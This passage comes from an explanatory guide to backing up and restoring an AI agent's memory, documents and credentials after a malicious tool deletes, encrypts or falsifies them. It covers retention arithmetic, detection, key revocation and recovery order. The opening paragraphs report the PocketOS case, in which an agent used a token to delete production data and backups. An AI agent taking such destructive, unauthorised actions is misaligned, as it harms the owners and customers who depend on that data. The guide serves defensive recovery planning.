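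Crane wrote that the agent had deleted the backups, but Railway's Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, even for customers who set up no backups. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from. PocketOS got its data back because the deletion made with the token had not destroyed every copy, but the company had to wait for Railway's staff to find one.

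Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every route for deleting a volume, and delays the deletion of backups too. This would have helped Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would do less against a malicious tool that deletes an agent's notes from a working database, because the volume is still there. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased part of a live database asked for the same recovery. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a volume.

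### Keeping a copy out of a tool's reach

*Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises keeping one backup copy offline or otherwise out of an attacker's reach. Many ransomware programs search for accessible backups and delete or encrypt them, according to CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* (last revised in 2023).

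An agent's backup needs its own login. Often, the agent's machine sends copies to a storage service using a login saved on that machine, and a malicious tool running as the user can find that login and delete the copies. It is safer for a separate backup computer to log in to the agent's machine and collect the files, because the agent's machine then holds no credentials for the backup. If the machine has to send the copies itself, its login should allow it to add new copies but not change or remove old ones.

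Survey evidence supports separate logins, but only indirectly. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. It reports that 79% of attacks began with an attempt to obtain or misuse someone's login. A summary by Sophos (2026) lists malicious email (26%), phishing (24%), compromised credentials (23%) and password guessing (6%) among the causes, which add up to 79%. That total is probably too high, because malicious email can deliver a program without stealing a login. It also covers how attackers first got in, not how often they reached the backups.

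The copy also needs separate storage. Snapshots on the same machine are not separate, and neither is a folder synchronised by a cloud service, because the service copies deletions and encrypted files to every device. Some of these services keep old versions for a few weeks, but a tool with access to the account may be able to remove those too. An external drive works if the owner unplugs it after each backup. A tool can still reach the drive while it is connected, so alternating between two drives is safer than using one. CISA suggests that organisations consider using a second cloud provider in case an attacker reaches every account at the first.

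Some storage services can also lock a copy so that even its owner cannot alter or delete it before a set date. CISA advises caution with such immutable storage because misconfiguring it can be expensive and it conflicts with some regulations. A locked copy raises the same problem with erasure requests as append-only memory. Souppaya and colleagues use "immutable" for something weaker, a database that does not automatically overwrite old data when new data arrives. This preserves a history, but an account with the right to delete can still remove it, as happened when the first JADEPUFFER attack removed the configuration records' history table.

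CISA recommends encrypting backups, which is sensible for an agent's memory because a stolen backup would expose all of it. But if the only decryption key is in the agent's credential store, a tool that deletes that store also makes every backup useless. The owner would then have data they cannot decrypt, like a victim of JADEPUFFER's discarded key. Keeping a printed copy of the key would prevent this.

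Both agencies also recommend practising the restoration. For a personal agent, the owner could restore last night's copy to a spare machine, start the agent with its tools switched off, and ask about a few things it should remember. This test would reveal a database file that the backup program copied halfway through a change, or a backup that includes OpenClaw's workspace but not its separate state directory. Railway recommends three kinds of backup for a PostgreSQL database, and describes one of them, an exported copy of the contents, as the kind the customer fully controls and can test cheaply. A rehearsal would also show that customers can restore Railway's volume backups only into the same project and environment.

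Victims that have backups may still pay a ransom. Everywan's *Restoring is not recovering* (2026), a company blog post about the Sophos survey, reports that 66% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted recovered it from backups, up from 54% the year before, while 48% paid a ransom. If both figures describe the same group, at least 14% did both. The figures do not show how many of the 34% that did not recover data from backups had backups that the attacker destroyed.

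### Six hundred lost records

Two measures describe how well a backup works. The recovery point is how much recent data the owner loses on restoring, and the recovery time is how long restoring takes. If an agent writes r records an hour, makes its last good copy at time b and suffers the attack at time a, the number of records lost is

r × (a − b)

Suppose an agent writes 40 records an hour, its daily backup runs at 02:00 and an attack comes at 17:00. The backup is 15 hours old, so the owner loses 600 records. The loss could reach 960 if the attack came just before the next backup, and it would average 480 if attacks were equally likely at any hour. Hourly backups would reduce the maximum loss to 40.

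The owner might recover some of the 600 from elsewhere. If the agent works through WhatsApp or Slack, those services may still have the messages it based its notes on. OpenClaw's transcripts are less dependable because they share a database file with the memory index. The owner should mark any notes rebuilt this way, since the agent may word them differently or draw different conclusions the second time.

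More frequent backups hardly change the recovery time. Suppose an attack happens at 17:00 and the owner notices it at 18:00. The owner then takes 30 minutes to isolate the machine and copy its disk, two hours to rebuild it, ten minutes to copy the memory back, 20 minutes to rebuild the vector index and ten minutes to replace each of 12 credentials. The agent is working again at 23:00, six hours after the attack. A faster backup drive would shorten only the ten minutes spent copying the memory back. A prepared system image, which CISA recommends, and an up-to-date list of credentials would save more time.

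These durations are invented, and research on agents offers little to replace them. Ding and colleagues found no figures for recovery time or recovery point in the 435 works they surveyed. Only 27 of those works provided any way to roll back an agent's state, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. No works from before 2025 offered rollback, and 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

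The survey identifies two early attempts at measurement. MEMPROBE tests whether an agent's memory is recoverable, separately from whether the agent completes its task. MTTR-A measures how long a group of agents takes to detect and recover from drift in its reasoning. Neither measures how many notes an owner loses when a tool deletes them, or how long the agent is out of use afterwards. The tests of YoloFS and AgentRewind don't provide these figures either, because they mainly counted repaired damage and completed tasks. An owner who wants a realistic figure has to rehearse a recovery and time it.

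### When nobody notices for 20 days

The calculation above assumes that the owner notices the attack before the last good copy expires. The owner usually notices encryption, because the agent can no longer read its files and an attacker who wants money has to leave a note. But deleting selected records may cause no error, in which case the next backup runs normally and saves the memory without them.

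Suppose a tool deletes some records, the owner notices after 20 days, and the backup system keeps daily copies for 14. The oldest surviving copy dates from six days after the deletion, so none of the copies contains the missing records. The owner loses all the deleted records, including any from years ago, rather than only those from the 15 hours before the attack.

To be sure of having a good copy, the owner needs to keep copies for at least

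D + I

where D is the longest time a deletion might go unnoticed and I is the time between copies. With daily copies and a delay of 20 days, that is 21 days. Railway's standard schedules show how differently the same service can perform under this rule.

| Schedule | Copies kept for | Longest delay that still leaves a good copy | Most new records lost at 40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 960 |
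| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days | 6,720 |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 days | 28,800 |

The last column gives the worst case, in which the tool deletes everything and the owner has only that backup schedule. An owner can turn on all three schedules, and would then lose at most a day of notes if they noticed the deletion within five days. After that, they would still have an older copy. The weekly schedule only just covers the 20-day example.

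Keeping copies of an agent's notes for longer costs little, especially if the backup system saves only the changes.

Earlier detection helps as much as longer storage. Counting the records each day is a weak test, because a tool could delete 300 on a day when the agent added 960, and the total would still rise by 660. Comparing record IDs is a better test. The owner should get an alert if an ID in yesterday's copy is missing from today's and the log of approved deletions doesn't list it. This comparison should run on the backup computer, where the tool can't change the result. It could reduce a 20-day delay to one day, but it would also need to compare checksums to catch a record that kept its ID and lost its contents.

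### What to restore and what to replace

Memory needs the most frequent backups because it is often the only copy, and the owner may not know what was in it and so be unable to recreate it. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real systems, 96% of which the systems had created without the user's explicit authorisation.

The documents in a knowledge base may also exist elsewhere, for example on a company's file server or a public website. The owner should check these copies before relying on them, since a web page can change or disappear. If the documents survive, the owner can rebuild the vector index from them. Restoring the old index instead may bring back passages that the owner had removed, since Ding and colleagues report that derived data can keep material after someone has deleted its source. A backup of the index is still useful when rebuilding would take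 days. The owner should store with it the name and version of the program that converts text into numbers, because an index made with one version may not work with another.

| Store | What to keep in the backup | What to do after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | Every record, with its source and date | Restore, after checking for false records |
| Knowledge base documents | Any document without a reliable copy elsewhere | Restore or collect again |
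| Vector index | The settings needed to rebuild it, and the index itself if it is very large | Rebuild from the documents |
| Credential store | A list of the accounts and keys, without the secret values | Revoke the old credentials and issue new ones |

### Why a restored key isn't enough

A tool normally has to read a credentials file to encrypt it. A tool that deletes the file may not have read it, but usually could have if it ran with the user's permissions. The owner can rarely prove that no copy left the machine. Restoring the file from a backup gets the agent working again but doesn't invalidate any stolen copy.

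Many services let a customer have several keys at once, so creating a new one often doesn't disable the old one. The owner has to revoke the old key separately. For an SSH key, that means removing the matching public key from every server that accepts it. The list of accounts in the backup helps an owner who has lost the .env file and may not remember everything it contained.

Keys that encrypt the owner's own data are an exception, because a new key cannot decrypt files encrypted with the old one. The owner has to recover the old key, decrypt the data and encrypt it again with a new key. These keys are the few secrets worth keeping in a backup, under separate protection.

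A break-in at Railway six months after the PocketOS deletion shows why intact credentials may still need replacing. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker entered Railway's systems in October 2026 and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings in which developers commonly put passwords and API keys. The break-in affected at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Even a perfect backup of the variables would not have helped, because the danger came from the attacker's copies.

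Services for storing secrets can undo a deletion for a limited time. Amazon's Secrets Manager keeps a deleted secret for 30 days by default, and the owner can set any period from 7 to 30 days. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault keeps deleted items for 90 days by default, with a minimum of 7. But someone with sufficient permission can tell Amazon's service to skip the waiting period. They can also permanently remove items from Microsoft's service early, unless the owner has turned on purge protection. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to delete secrets, and especially not to skip the waiting period.

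After an attack, the waiting period mainly prevents an outage. If 30 programs depend on a deleted database password, the owner can restore it to keep them running, then replace it in an orderly way an hour later. That is reasonable for a password that opens only an internal database, but even an hour may be too long for a key that anyone on the internet could use.

### Records that should not come back

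Souppaya and colleagues advise verifying a backup's integrity before restoring from it. A checksum can show that the copy has not changed since the backup program made it, but not that the memory was sound at the time. If a malicious tool added false records for ten days before it deleted anything, backups made during those days will contain the false records, and their checksums will still match.

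Restoring a backup made before the tool was installed removes the tool's false records but also ten days of genuine notes. At 40 an hour, that is 9,600 records, too many for most people to read. If each record carries its source and date, the owner can restore the backup, add back the later notes that came directly from the user, and review the rest. These labels help only if the tool could not write them. The false records may also have influenced summaries that the agent wrote later. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad record and restores only what passes a check. The method needs a record of each summary's sources, which many systems discard when they condense old notes.

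Records that were accurate when backed up can also cause trouble when restored. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat an irreversible action or reuse a spent permission. Suppose the agent pays an invoice at 11:00, and that night the owner restores the backup made at 02:00. The restored task list still shows the invoice as unpaid, and may still include the user's approval to pay it. Before letting the agent send money or messages again, the owner should compare its open tasks with bank statements and sent mail.

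Restoring an agent's memory from a backup brings back anything users have asked the agent to forget since the backup was made. The owner can keep a list of deletion requests and repeat the deletions after every restore. Identifying each record by number keeps the private details out of the list. The list has to be stored outside the memory, or the restore would replace it with an older version.

### The order of recovery

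For an agent on one machine, CISA's general checklist and the particular problems of agents suggest the following order.

1. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop the agent and its tools. At the backup system, suspend the automatic removal of old copies, since the only good one may be about to expire.
2. Copy the affected disk. It may contain evidence, recoverable files or, after an attack like ENCFORGE's, the encrypted key needed for decryption.
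3. From a different, clean device, revoke every credential that the tool could have read.
4. Rebuild the machine from trusted installation files, leaving out the malicious tool.
5. Restore the memory and documents to a separate folder, check them, and copy back what is sound. Rebuild the vector index.
6. Issue new credentials, each with no more access than its task requires.
7. Start the agent without the ability to send, pay or delete, and return those abilities once its notes and open tasks look right.

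This order treats credentials somewhat differently from CISA's. CISA puts password resets after cleaning and rebuilding, which makes sense because malware still on the machine could steal a new password as soon as someone typed it. But a thief can keep using an old API key throughout the rebuilding. The owner can prevent this by revoking the old keys early and issuing new ones late. The agent can't work in the meantime, but it is disconnected anyway.

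Isolation has to come before revocation because some malware, such as Mini Shai-Hulud, wipes the home folder when a stolen token stops working. Disconnecting the machine could also trigger a wipe if the malware reacts to losing its connection. If the machine holds the only copy of valuable files, switching it off before revoking anything is safer for them. CISA treats powering down as a last resort because it destroys evidence in the computer's working memory, but an individual with no backup may reasonably care more about the files.

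A backup of the settings file made after the user installed the malicious tool may contain the entry that starts the tool at every launch, and some entries would download it again even onto a rebuilt machine. The owner should rewrite the list of servers by hand and manually check any restored hooks and skills.
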